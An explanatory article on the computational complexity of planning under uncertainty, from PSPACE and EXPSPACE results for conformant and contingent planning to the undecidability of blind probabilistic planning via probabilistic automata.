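Some problems have no conformant plan. *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey, gives the example of a robot that has to make sure a window is locked. The robot knows that the window is shut, but not whether it is locked. It can push the window up or down only if the window is unlocked, and can flip the lock only if the window is shut. Flipping the lock is therefore the only action possible in both cases, but it locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one, so the robot still can't be sure the window is locked. With a sensor the problem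 is trivial, because the robot can check the window and flip the lock only if it needs to.

Whether a robot needs a sensor can depend on the details of its actions. If attempting an impossible action did no harm, as when the corridor robot runs into a wall, the window robot would not need one. It could push up, flip the lock, push down and flip the lock again, which leaves the window locked in both cases.

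### From states to sets of states

Conformant planning extends classical planning. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a classical plan exists is PSPACE-complete when the problem is described compactly. With n yes-or-no variables there are 2^n states, and a plan never needs to visit a state twice, because removing the steps between the two visits leaves a valid plan. The shortest plan therefore has fewer than 2^n steps.

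That can still be far too many steps to store, so the algorithm splits the problem in half. To check whether a plan of up to N steps leads from one state to another, it tries every state as the midpoint and checks each half the same way. It reuses the same memory for both halves, so it stores only about one midpoint for each level of halving. With 20 variables, a plan may have up to 1,048,575 steps, but the algorithm stores only about 20 midpoints of 20 bits each. This saves memory but takes more time, because the algorithm may have to try a great many combinations of midpoints.

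Bylander showed that planning is also PSPACE-hard by translating Turing machines into planning problems. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time according to fixed rules. If the tape has polynomial length, each cell can have its own variables for the symbol it contains. Three planning actions then carry out one step of the machine, and a plan that reaches the goal exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Bylander found only a few cases that can be solved in polynomial time, including problems whose actions have no preconditions.

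Bylander concluded that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, so theories that require them cannot explain intelligence. But the theorem is a worst-case result, and Bylander also reported that most instances can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about how they arise.

A conformant planner has no sensors, so it tracks the set of states it could be in, called a belief state. An action leads from each belief state to exactly one next belief state, even if its effect on a single state is uncertain, so the planner can search belief states much as a classical planner searches states. But n Boolean variables give 2^n states, and therefore 2^(2^n) sets of states. Haslum and Jonsson used this count to bound the length of plans. A conformant plan never needs to return to the same belief state, so if one exists, there is one with at most 2^(2^n) steps.

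The halfway method still works, but it now needs exponential memory, so conformant planning is in EXPSPACE. With 20 variables, recording a belief state takes one bit per state, or about 131 kilobytes, and the number of levels rises from about 20 to about a million. The total is about 137 gigabytes for 20 variables and 144 petabytes for 30.

Haslum and Jonsson proved that deciding whether a conformant plan exists is also EXPSPACE-hard, by a reduction from a question about regular expressions with exponents. A regular expression is a pattern that matches some strings of letters and not others. For example, (a^2 or b^2)^2 matches aaaa, aabb, bbaa and bbbb. Deciding whether such an expression matches every string over its alphabet is EXPSPACE-complete. In the planning version, each letter is an action, and the hidden state is the state of an automaton that checks the letters against the pattern.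 The automaton may have several options at a step, so the effect of an action is uncertain. The plan must leave the automaton in a non-accepting state whichever options it takes. A conformant plan is therefore a string that the expression does not match, so one exists exactly when the expression does not match every string.

The exponents make the problem hard because a short exponent can represent a very long stretch of letters. For example, the expression (a or b)* a (a or b)^999999, where the star means any number of repetitions, describes the strings of a's and b's that have an a in the millionth place from the end. An automaton that reads from left to right cannot determine which letter is the millionth from the end until the string ends, so at every a it may or may not start counting. After a million letters, the set of possible counter values identifies exactly which of the last million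 letters were a's. The counter needs only 20 yes-or-no variables. A set of states can thus store a million bits, although each state takes up only a few dozen.

### Restrictions that lower the class

Haslum and Jonsson identified two kinds of problem that are only PSPACE-complete, because their belief states have short descriptions. In one, the effects of every action are certain and do not depend on the current state. "Close the valve" is such an action, since it leaves the valve closed whatever its position was before. The combined effect of any sequence of these actions is a list of which variables it sets to true, which it sets to false, and which it leaves alone. With 20 variables there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, such lists, compared with 2^1048576 belief states. Moving left in the corridor does not qualify, because the robot's new cell depends on its old one.

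The other restriction is that every variable is known to be true, known to be false, or unknown and independent of all the others. This again gives 3^n belief states. The corridor violates this condition after a single move. If three variables number its eight cells from 000 to 111, moving left rules out only 111. Each variable is still unknown, but the three are no longer independent, because they can't all be 1.

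Limiting the length of the plan also makes the problem easier. Haslum and Jonsson showed that finding a conformant plan of polynomial length is in PSPACE, because an algorithm can guess the plan and then check every possible outcome one by one. They left open whether the problem is also PSPACE-hard. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* reports that Turner later placed it lower, at the second or third level of the polynomial hierarchy, depending on the assumptions about actions. At the second level, the question is "is there a plan such that, for every start and every outcome, the plan works?" Even a short plan is hard to check, because 20 unknown variables already allow about a million starting states. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) describes a planner that exploits another restriction, a small "width", which most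 test problems satisfy.

### One watched cell on an exponentially long tape

Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, gave a more direct proof that conformant planning is EXPSPACE-hard. The plan has to simulate a Turing machine with an exponentially long tape. Bylander's translation would give every cell its own variables, which is impossible here because the planning problem would become exponentially large. Rintanen's version instead keeps track of a single cell, the watched cell. Its variables describe four things:

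- the internal state of the machine
- the position of the head, which reads and writes the tape
- the position of the watched cell
- the symbol in the watched cell

The watched cell may be any cell on the tape. It stays the same throughout, and the planner never finds out which one it is. Twenty variables are enough to number 1,048,576 cells.

Each action stands for one step of the machine, such as "in state q, read 0, write 1 and move right". The planner can take this action only if the machine is in state q. If the head is on the watched cell, that cell must also contain a 0. If the head is elsewhere, the planning problem's current state does not record the symbol under it, so the planner could take an action that reads the wrong symbol.

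Suppose the tape has four cells containing 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the head is on cell 2. There are four possible states, one for each cell that might be watched, and together they describe the whole tape. If the next action reads a 1, it is possible when the watched cell is 1, 3 or 4, but impossible when it is cell 2, which contains a 0. A conformant plan has to work in all four cases, so it cannot take this action next. For the same reason, it can't misread any other cell. It must therefore follow the machine's computation, and it reaches the goal exactly when the machine accepts.

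The hidden cell plays the same role as the hidden clause in Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's proof, and the argument again depends on requiring a plan that is certain to work. On a tape with a million cells, a plan that misreads one cell once fails only if that cell is the hidden one, so it works for all but one of the million possible choices. That may be good enough in practice, but such a plan proves nothing about the machine.

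The construction also shows that some problems do need plans of doubly exponential length, as the upper bound of 2^(2^n) steps allows. A machine can use its tape as a binary counter and stop only when the counter is full. On 64 cells it counts through 2^64 values, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and the plan needs at least one action for each. A robot that carried out a billion actions per second would take about 585 years, although the planning problem has only a few dozen variables. Doubling the length of the tape adds two variables, one for the head and one for the watched cell, and squares the number of values.

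### Why branching adds another step

Rintanen also proved that contingent planning, where the plan can branch on observations, is 2-EXP-complete when observations are partial and actions may have uncertain effects.

The proof uses alternating Turing machines, which extend ordinary ones with two kinds of step. The machine accepts at a "there is" step if at least one of its possible next moves leads to acceptance, and at a "for all" step only if all of them do. A branching plan has the same structure. At a "there is" step, the planner chooses one action. At a "for all" step, it takes an action with several possible outcomes, observes which one occurred and continues with the matching branch. A plan that succeeds in every case exists exactly when the machine accepts.

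With full observability, the translation needs only this and a tape of polynomial length. With partial observability, Rintanen adds the watched cell, so the tape can be exponentially long. The planner sees the machine's internal state, the symbol it last wrote and the direction the head last moved. From these it can tell which branch to follow, but never which cell is being watched.

Branching raises the complexity because the halfway method no longer works. A plan without branches is in exactly one belief state at its midpoint, so an algorithm can try each candidate in turn, but a branching plan may be in any one of a vast number of belief states by then and needs a way to continue from each. An algorithm can instead list all the belief states and mark those that meet the goal. It then marks every belief state in which some action is certain to lead to a marked one, and repeats this until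 nothing changes. The running time is polynomial in the number of belief states and therefore doubly exponential in the number of variables. Rintanen relies on a 1981 theorem that alternating machines with polynomial memory can solve exactly the problems in EXP, and those with exponential memory exactly the problems in 2-EXP.

Plans may also contain loops. For example, a plan to roll a die until it shows a six succeeds with probability 1, although no fixed number of rolls is certain to be enough. Loops create a gap in the proof because a machine that can run forever on some branch does not accept, while the matching plan might still count as a success. Rintanen closes this gap by requiring the plan to count its steps. The count can be doubly exponential, so it can have exponentially many binary digits, and the planning problem tracks only one of them.

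Adding 1 to a binary number changes one digit from 0 to 1 and every lower digit from 1 to 0, as when 0111 becomes 1000. Before each step, the plan must specify which digit changes from 0 to 1. If the specified digit is too low, it is already 1. If it is too high, a lower digit is still 0 when all of them should be 1. Either mistake makes the plan fail if the digit with the wrong value is the watched one. A valid plan must work whichever digit is watched, so it has to count correctly and stop before the counter is full.

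### What the planner sees and how certain its actions are

This table gives Rintanen's summary of the results for compact descriptions with several possible starting states. An action is deterministic if its effect in any given state is certain.

| What the planner observes | Deterministic actions | Nondeterministic actions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
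| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

When the planner observes everything and its actions are deterministic, it only has to solve a classical planning problem from the starting state it observes. An algorithm can check each possible starting state in turn, reusing the same memory, so the problem stays in PSPACE. Nondeterministic actions force the plan to branch repeatedly, which raises the complexity to EXP.

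Without observations, planning is in the same complexity class whether actions are deterministic or nondeterministic. The watched-cell construction uses only deterministic actions, so uncertainty about the initial state alone makes the problem EXPSPACE-hard. Nondeterministic actions add uncertainty, but the planner still searches for a single path through the same set of belief states.

When the planner observes part of the state, deterministic actions limit the effect of branching, as they did for a fixed number of steps. All the branches together never contain more possible states than there were possible starting states. An algorithm can therefore store a midpoint for every branch in exponential memory and use a version of the halfway method again. Nondeterministic actions remove this limit, and the complexity class rises to 2-EXP.

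If there is only one possible starting state, every problem in the deterministic column becomes classical planning, so the two EXPSPACE entries there fall to PSPACE. The nondeterministic column stays the same.

Going from full to partial observability makes the problem provably harder in both columns, because EXPSPACE is strictly larger than PSPACE and 2-EXP is strictly larger than EXP. It is still open whether 2-EXP is strictly larger than EXPSPACE, and whether EXPSPACE is strictly larger than EXP. For the finite-horizon problems in the previous section, nobody has proved that hiding the state makes planning harder.

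The classes also stay the same for some tasks that never end. Rintanen's *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* considers plans that must keep a condition true forever, such as keeping an area clean, and plans that must reach a goal again and again, such as fetching the mail. Both problems are EXP-complete with full observability and 2-EXP-complete with partial observability. The same results hold when a plan must keep the worst-case cost over any stretch of a given length within a limit, because each possible execution either respects the limit or does not. Expected cost depends instead on the probabilities of all possible executions together.

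When the planner must reach a goal repeatedly, the set of possible states is no longer enough to determine its next action. Suppose there are three states, a, b and c, of which b is the goal, and the planner has no sensors and does not know where it starts. One action swaps a and b, and the other swaps b and c. All three states remain possible whatever the planner does. If it only repeats the first action, it never reaches the goal from c, and if it only repeats the second, it never reaches the goal from a. It has to alternate between them, so its choice depends on what it did last, even though the set of possible states never changes. The paper's algorithm therefore also records how many steps each possible state is from its next visit to the goal.

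### Why sensors can make the problem harder

Giving some sensors to a planner with nondeterministic actions raises the complexity class of the planning problem from EXPSPACE to 2-EXP, even though sensors never make the best achievable result worse. The planner can ignore them, because every conformant plan is also a contingent plan that has no branches.

The two classes belong to different questions. One is whether a conformant plan, meaning one without branches, exists, and the other is whether any plan exists, with or without branches. The window robot has a branching plan but no conformant one. Finding a conformant plan answers both questions, but when there is none, a branching plan may still exist. Ruling that out can mean searching through all the ways a plan might respond to its observations. A planner with sensors can always look for a conformant plan first, so the extra difficulty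 arises only in problems that have none, where a planner without sensors would fail.

More information can also make the problem easier. With nondeterministic actions, the complexity class is EXPSPACE for no observations, 2-EXP for partial observations and EXP for full observations. Full observations reduce every belief state to a single state, so the plan branches over 2^n states instead of 2^(2^n) sets of states. Partial observations allow the plan to branch, but the planner still has to work with sets of possible states.

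*Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Bonet, 2006) studies plans between these extremes, which may branch only a fixed number of times. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with three positions and three colours, no branching is needed, because three guesses chosen in advance are enough to identify any of the 27 codes from the answers. For problems in which the planner can see the whole state, Bonet showed that deciding whether there is a plan with at most k branch points is EXPSPACE-complete for any fixed k, but only EXP-complete with unlimited branching. A planner restricted to a few branch points has to act blindly between them, so it again has to deal with sets of states. Finding a plan with limited branching is therefore at least as hard as finding one that can branch freely, and possibly harder.

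### Flat descriptions and short plans

Blind planning was NP-complete in the previous section, even for plans that must be certain to work, because the reduction from formulas already requires a perfect score. NP is far below EXPSPACE, and the difference comes from the encoding and the permitted length of the plan. The classes below are for blind plans that must succeed in every case, and "short" means polynomial in the length of the description.

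| Description | Short plans only | No limit on length |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact | Second or third level of the polynomial hierarchy | EXPSPACE-complete |

With a flat description of N states and no limit on length, a plan may have to pass through a large share of the 2^N sets of states and so be too long to write down. The halfway method still needs only polynomial memory, because each set can be stored in N bits. Yu and colleagues point out that their PSPACE result agrees with Haslum and Jonsson's EXPSPACE result, because n variables describe 2^n states.

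In automata theory, a sequence of actions synchronises an automaton if it brings every possible starting state to the same final state, as seven moves left do in the corridor. If all N states are possible at the start and every action is always possible, an algorithm can quickly test whether such a sequence exists. It checks that, for each pair of states, some sequence brings both to the same state. If so, the planner can merge two possible states, then two of those that remain, and so on until one is left. If some pair can never merge, no sequence synchronises the automaton.

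The test does not work if only some of the states are possible at the start. A pair that can never merge may not matter, and a sequence that merges one pair may lead a third state to where it can never join them. The test also does not work if some actions are impossible in some states. *Subset Synchronization and Careful Synchronization of Binary Finite Automata* (2014) reports that both versions of the problem are PSPACE-complete. *Lower Bounds for Synchronizing Word Lengths in Partial Automata* (2018) shows that when actions can be impossible, the shortest synchronising sequence can be exponentially long in the number of states, even with only three actions.

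Plan length also explains why blind probabilistic planning appears easier than conformant planning. For compact descriptions and long horizons, the probabilistic problem is only NEXP-complete, but this result covers plans with at most exponentially many steps, while a conformant plan may need doubly exponentially many. Without that limit on plan length, the probabilistic problem is undecidable. This explanation, due to Rintanen, is more convincing than that of Haslum and Jonsson, who compared the probabilistic result with their own and took the difference as a sign that planning is harder when the planner knows which outcomes are possible but not how probable they are.

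The complexity of contingent planning also drops by one exponential when the input lists every state explicitly. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger proved in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) that deciding whether a planner in a POMDP can reach its goal with probability 1 is EXP-complete in the number of states. They also showed that such a policy may need exponential memory. According to *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (2012), the problem is in the same complexity class if the plan must reach the goal in every possible course of events. This stricter requirement excludes plans like rolling a die until it shows a six, because the six might never come.

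Deciding whether the planner has any chance of reaching the goal is far easier than deciding whether it can be certain to reach it. Chatterjee and colleagues note that an algorithm only has to look for a path from the start to the goal. If there is one, a planner that picks its actions at random will follow it with some positive probability, and needs neither sensors nor memory. Both certain success and any chance of success are decidable because they depend only on which outcomes are possible, not on how probable they are.

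## Why can no algorithm solve every problem that has no time limit?

Planners often want more than a bare chance of success but don't need certainty, so they may look for a plan that reaches the goal with probability above 0.9. If the planner has no sensors and no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can determine for every problem whether such a plan exists. The same is true of planning with partial observations, because planning without sensors is a special case of it. If the planner always sees the state, the problem is an MDP, and an algorithm can compute the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal in polynomial time.

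Some blind problems are still easy. Suppose a depot is equally likely to be at any of eight sites, and each visit to the right site finds it with probability 0.9. The patrol sends no reports, and the planner wants a chance of success above 0.99. Two visits to every site give exactly 0.99, and a third visit to any site raises this to about 0.991, so the shortest good plan has 17 visits. The calculation is simple because a visit never lowers the chance of success. In general, an action may help in one state and do harm in another, so the chance of success can rise and fall as the plan gets longer.

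A computer can always search through the plans in order of length and calculate each one's chance of success. If a plan with a high enough chance exists, the search eventually finds it. If not, the search goes on forever and never shows that there is none. No algorithm can determine in every case whether such a plan exists, so the problem is undecidable.

### Plans as words

This kind of planning problem is equivalent to a question about probabilistic finite automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter moves it to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. The automaton accepts the word if it is in an accepting state after the last letter. As Fijalkow (2017) explains in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, a probabilistic automaton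 is a POMDP in which the controller observes nothing. Each action is a letter, each plan is a word, and the plan's chance of success is the probability that the automaton accepts the word.

The emptiness problem asks whether an automaton accepts any word with probability above a threshold λ. Each action i has a matrix M_i, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′. Let π be the row of starting probabilities, and let f be a column with a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state. The question is whether some sequence of actions i1, i2, …, im satisfies

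π M_i1 M_i2 … M_im f > λ

The automaton's result depends on its state after the last letter, whereas a planner might reach a goal and then leave it. An extra action called "stop" removes this difference by taking every accepting state to a goal that the process never leaves, and every other state to a dead end.

Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that the emptiness problem is undecidable. Azaria Paz reproduced their proof in a 1971 book and credited them in the notes, but most later authors, including Fijalkow, credit Paz. Rote (2024) traces this history in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*. Volker Claus published a second proof in 1981, which researchers largely forgot. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton found an independent proof in 1989, using ideas Rūsiņš Freivalds had published in 1981.

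### From word pairs to actions

Rote (2025) gives a compact proof that follows Claus's approach in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*. It starts from the Post correspondence problem, which gives a list of word pairs that can be used in any order and as often as needed. The task is to decide whether some sequence of pairs makes the first words, joined together, spell the same string as the second words.

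For example, let pair A be (a, ab) and pair B be (bb, b). Using A and then B gives abb for both the first strings and the second strings, so this sequence is a solution. Using B and then A gives bba and bab, which do not match.

No algorithm solves every such puzzle. Word pairs can encode the rules of a computer program so that the two strings match only if they spell out a run of the program from start to finish. An algorithm for the puzzle would therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

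In the planning problem, each pair becomes an action, and the planner wins by choosing a sequence of pairs that match. Because the process has only a few states and the two strings can grow without limit, the strings are stored in the probabilities of those states, which can have any number of digits. Rote writes a as 11 and b as 12 and puts a decimal point in front, so abb becomes 0.111212. Joining strings then takes simple arithmetic. If x₁ is the value of a string with d₁ digits and x₂ is the value of the string that follows it, the joined string has the value x₁ + 10^(−d₁) × x₂. For a followed by bb, this is 0.11 + 0.01 × 0.1212 = 0.111212.

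Multiplying matrices performs the same calculation. With semicolons separating the rows,

(1, 0; x₁, 10^(−d₁)) × (1, 0; x₂, 10^(−d₂)) = (1, 0; x₁ + 10^(−d₁) x₂, 10^(−d₁−d₂))

Let x and y be the values of the two strings that a plan produces. Rote uses matrices with six rows and six columns, which keep track of x² , y² and xy as well as x and y. These give the squared difference, since (x − y)² = x² − 2xy + y². The proof then depends on the sign of

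Q = 10^(−2d)/99 − (x − y)²

where d is the number of digits in the first string. If the strings match, the square is zero and Q is positive. If they differ, Rote's argument implies that x and y are at least 0.11 × 10^(−d) apart. The square is then at least 0.0121 × 10^(−2d). This is more than the first term, which is about 0.0101 × 10^(−2d), so Q is negative.

| Plan | First string | Second string | Q |
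|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1112 | −4.3 × 10^−7 |
| B, then A | 121211 | 121112 | −9.8 × 10^−9 |
| A, then B | 111212 | 111212 | +1.0 × 10^−14 |

These matrices do not yet describe probabilities, because their rows do not sum to 1 and the starting row needed to extract Q has negative entries. Rote changes the coordinates and adds a seventh state so that all rows and columns sum to 1. The next step replaces each matrix by a mixture of 1% of itself and 99% of a matrix that moves the process to each of the seven states with equal probability. This makes every entry positive. After a similar adjustment to the starting row, a plan of m actions succeeds with probability

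1/7 + (0.01^m / 14) × Q

A plan therefore has a better chance than 1/7 exactly when its two strings match. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a plan exists would solve every Post correspondence problem, so no such algorithm exists.

A plan with no actions is still a loophole, because it produces two empty strings, which match. Rote closes this loophole by using puzzles in which every solution begins with one particular pair and never uses it again. The starting probabilities already include the effect of this pair, so the planner chooses only the pairs that follow.

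### Seven states and six buttons

Turlough Neary showed in 2015 that the Post correspondence problem is undecidable even with five pairs. Rote found an error in Neary's proof and a way to fix it. The starting probabilities encode one pair, leaving four for the actions, so blind planning is undecidable with seven states and four actions.

The actions can even be the same in every instance. Yuri Matiyasevich and Géraud Sénizergues constructed undecidable puzzles with seven pairs, and later authors noticed that six of these can stay fixed and only the pair that comes first has to vary. Rote again includes the first pair in the starting probabilities, which leaves seven states and six fixed actions. The abstract of Rote's paper gives five actions, but the theorem and its proof give six.

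Suppose a sealed machine has six buttons whose effects are fully known, and only the probabilities of its seven starting states vary between instances. No algorithm can determine, for every such set of probabilities, whether some sequence of buttons gives a better chance of success than 1/7. With two fixed buttons, Rote's undecidability proof needs 28 states. Claus showed that the problem is decidable for machines with two states, but the smallest number of states for which it is undecidable is unknown.

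The winning margin in this construction is extremely small. In the example above, A followed by B succeeds with probability 1/7 plus about 7 × 10^−20. Each further action multiplies the margin of a matching plan by at most 10^−6, because the mixing contributes a factor of 0.01 and each added letter a factor of at most 10^−4. For a matching plan of 100 actions, the margin is below 10^−600.

As long as no word is empty, every plan's chance of success here is within one ten-millionth of 1/7, so a planner who would accept a nearly optimal plan can choose any plan. If all undecidable problems were like this, undecidability would matter only to someone who needed to compare probabilities exactly.

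### Almost certain success or almost certain failure

For any small ε, Condon and Lipton's proof produces planning problems in which either some plan succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε or every plan succeeds with probability at most ε. No algorithm can always tell which is the case, so the problem is undecidable even when the gap between the two cases is large.

The proof uses two-counter machines, simple computers with a finite program and two counters. At each step, the machine checks whether each counter is zero and may add or subtract 1. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can determine for every one of them whether it stops. In the planning problem, the planner has to submit a transcript of a run that stops. Each symbol in the transcript is an action, and a counter value of n is written as a block of n identical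 symbols.

The process that checks the transcript has finitely many states. This is enough to check that the machine's program moves from one step to the next correctly, but not to remember a counter that may grow without limit. For the counters, the process has to use chance. In Rote's version of the proof, it compares two blocks by flipping four coins:

- For the verdict "different", it flips a red coin twice for every symbol in the first block and an orange coin twice for every symbol in the second.
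- For the verdict "same", it flips a blue coin and a green coin once for every symbol in either block.

A verdict wins if at least one of its two coins comes up heads every time and neither of the other verdict's coins does. Usually no coin does, so the comparison remains undecided.

If each block has 16 symbols, the process flips every coin 32 times, so the two verdicts are equally likely. If the blocks instead have 10 and 22 symbols, the process flips the red coin only 20 times, so "different" has a chance of about 2^−20. It still flips the blue and green coins 32 times each, so "same" has a chance of about 2 × 2^−32, which is 2,048 times smaller. The process also tracks the difference in length modulo 12. This catches every difference that is not a multiple of 12, so the coins are needed only for differences of 12 or more.

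The process makes such a comparison for every change in either counter. It counts the transcript as correct if all the comparisons give "same" and as incorrect if all of them give "different". For a valid transcript, these two outcomes are equally likely. A transcript with an error is at least 2,048 times more likely to count as incorrect than as correct.

Almost every reading of a transcript gives neither "correct" nor "incorrect", so the planner has to submit the same transcript repeatedly. The process accepts at the first "correct" and rejects at the tenth "incorrect". With enough copies of a valid transcript, it rejects with probability only about 1/1,024. If the machine never stops, every transcript contains an error, and the process rejects with probability at least about 0.995. Replacing 10 and 12 with larger numbers brings the probabilities of accepting a valid transcript and rejecting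 an invalid one as close to 1 as one likes.

The winning margin is large, but the winning plan is extremely long. Rote estimates that a run of m steps needs about 5 × 4^(m²) copies of its transcript, or about 8 × 10^60 copies for ten steps. Plans with slightly too few copies have intermediate chances of success, so the gap applies to the best chance a planner can achieve and not to every plan.

Fijalkow gives a shorter proof of a similar gap, based on a construction by Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj from 2010. It turns a slight advantage into near certainty. Suppose a plan w succeeds with probability 0.51 and the planner runs it 200 times in a row:

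1. A coin flip puts the process on the left or the right.
2. On the left, the process stays there as long as w succeeds each time, and returns to the start if w fails.
3. On the right, it stays there as long as w fails each time, and returns to the start if w succeeds.
4. After the 200 runs, the planner wins if the process is on the left and loses if it is on the right. If the process is back at the start, a new round begins.

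The process is still on the left with probability ½ × 0.51^200 and still on the right with probability ½ × 0.49^200. The first number is about 3,000 times the second, so once a round has a result, the planner has almost certainly won. Each round has a result with probability of only about 1.6 × 10^−59, but the planner has no time limit. Increasing the number of runs per round brings the chance of winning as close to 1 as desired. If no plan succeeds with probability above ½, the left is never more likely than the right, and the planner wins with probability at most ½.

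This construction also works with small automata. Rote applies it to a six-state version of the word-pair problem, in which each final state has its own payoff, and gets a problem with 15 states and six actions. Either some plans come arbitrarily close to certain success, or every plan's chance of success stays below a limit that can be set as low as one likes, and no algorithm can always tell which is the case.

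Therefore, no algorithm can even estimate the best chance of success to within, say, 0.2 for every blind planning problem, because such an estimate would distinguish a chance of 1 from a chance of at most ½.

### Certain success is still decidable

An algorithm can determine whether a plan is certain to succeed, but not always whether plans come arbitrarily close to certainty. Certain success depends only on which states are possible. The sealed machine's seven states form just 127 nonempty sets, so an algorithm can examine them all.

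For the sealed machine, it is trivial to decide whether a plan is certain to succeed. Every button can lead from any state to any other, so all seven states are possible after the first press and every later one, and no plan is certain to succeed or certain to fail. The problem is hard only because of the states' probabilities, which may take a new combination of values after every press, so the search never runs out of belief states to examine.

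### Four ways of judging an endless plan

Madani, Hanks and Condon applied the results on automata to planning in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999) and published a longer version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, in 2003. They proved that for each of four objectives (total reward, average reward, avoidance of bad states and discounted reward), it is undecidable whether a plan can exceed a given threshold.

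Reaching a goal is a special case of planning for total reward without discounting. Boutilier and colleagues point out that if the planner gets a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, the expected total reward equals the chance of success. Both the exact question and its approximation are therefore undecidable for total reward.

The same result holds for average reward if the planner gets a reward of 1 at every step after reaching the goal. The long-run average is then 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Lusena and colleagues use a construction by Madani and colleagues that translates a Turing machine into a blind planning problem. If the machine stops, exactly one plan has an average reward of at least 1 − δ and all others have at most δ, where δ can be arbitrarily small. If the machine never stops, no plan exceeds δ. An algorithm that approximated the best average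 reward could therefore be used to determine whether the machine stops.

An algorithm can still find a nearly optimal plan for average reward, but it may not be able to confirm that no better one exists. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) proved that some policy with finite memory comes within any chosen error of the best value. A blind planner can achieve this by carrying out one sequence of actions and then repeating another forever. An algorithm can list all such plans and calculate their averages, so it eventually finds one that exceeds the threshold by a clear margin if one exists, but otherwise it never stops searching.

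In an avoidance problem, the task is to decide whether some plan stays out of certain bad states forever with a probability above a threshold. A search can confirm some negative answers, because the best chance of staying safe for H steps never rises as H increases. If that chance drops below the threshold for some H, no plan is good enough. But finding that it is still above the threshold after a million steps doesn't confirm a positive answer, because it may fall below the threshold later.

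Discounting makes later rewards count for less, but the exact question is still undecidable. Suppose the planner for the sealed machine may stop at any time, and receives a reward of 6 for stopping in the accepting state and −1 for stopping in any other state. If the chance of being in the accepting state is P, the expected reward is 6P − (1 − P) = 7P − 1, which is positive exactly when P is above 1/7. If the planner stops after t steps, discounting multiplies this reward by γ^t, which shrinks it but doesn't change its sign. Determining whether any plan has a positive expected discounted reward is therefore as hard as determining whether any plan has a chance above 1/7 of stopping in the accepting state.

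### What discounting and deadlines change

Discounting does make approximation possible. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first H steps are worth at most

γ^H + γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + … = γ^H / (1 − γ)

If rewards range from 0 to 1 and are discounted by a factor of γ per step, a planner that ignores all rewards after the first H steps loses at most γ^H/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.95, the largest possible total is 20. Limiting the loss to 0.1, a small fraction of that total, requires 0.95^H to be at most 0.005, so 104 steps are enough. The same limit requires 688 steps for γ = 0.99 and 9,206 for γ = 0.999.

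For discounted rewards, the bound above lets an algorithm approximate the optimal value to within any fixed error by solving the problem for the first H steps. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto accordingly list discounted approximation as decidable. The abstract by Madani and colleagues extends their results to "corresponding approximation problems", and Boutilier and colleagues write that near-optimal solutions are undecidable for discounted rewards as well, but the bound shows that this is wrong for any fixed error. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs*, a 2024 paper on blind planning, attributes much of the difficulty of average rewards to the lack of discounting, which shrinks the effect of later steps. Any finite number of initial steps makes up a negligible share of an endless average.

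For discounted rewards, the only undecidable cases are those where the best value exactly equals the threshold. An approximation with a small enough error can show whether the best value is above or below the threshold, even if the difference is only 0.001. But when the two are equal, no approximation can rule out a slightly higher or lower value, and the algorithm can't determine whether a smaller error would do so. In the stopping problem, this happens whenever the word pairs have no solution, because the best reward is then exactly 0.

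Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for robust POMDPs, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities within known limits. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, they show that whether the expected value exceeds a threshold is decidable for a finite horizon and undecidable for total and average reward over an infinite one. For discounted reward, the value can be approximated to any precision, but the threshold question is still undecidable. They leave open whether this also holds for two criteria that penalise risk, mean-variance and entropic risk.

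A fixed deadline makes the exact question decidable too. With two actions and 104 steps, a blind planner has 2^104 (about 2 × 10^31) full-length plans, and a computer could in principle try them all and report the best. The question is also decidable if every action subtracts a fixed amount from the plan's value. If success is worth 1 and each action subtracts 0.001, a blind plan with more than 1,000 actions loses more than it can gain, so the computer can ignore it.

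A planner with a deadline therefore faces the NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems described earlier, which are decidable but may take far too long to solve. A deadline also excludes the plans that Condon and Lipton's proof relies on. No operation could include 8 × 10^60 repetitions, so if success requires that many, a planner with a realistic deadline will fail whether or not it has an algorithm.

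### What undecidability means for a single problem

Undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every instance, but it does not make any particular instance unsolvable. A planner may use some special feature of a sealed machine to find a winning sequence of buttons or prove that none exists. If a winning sequence exists, a plain search will find it, given enough time.

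There is no general way to know in advance how much time is enough. For conformant planning, the shortest plan for a problem with n variables has at most 2^(2^n) steps. But for blind planning with a probability threshold, no computable function of the problem's size, doubly exponential or otherwise, bounds the length of the shortest plan that meets the threshold. If one did, an algorithm could solve every problem by trying every plan up to that length and then stopping.

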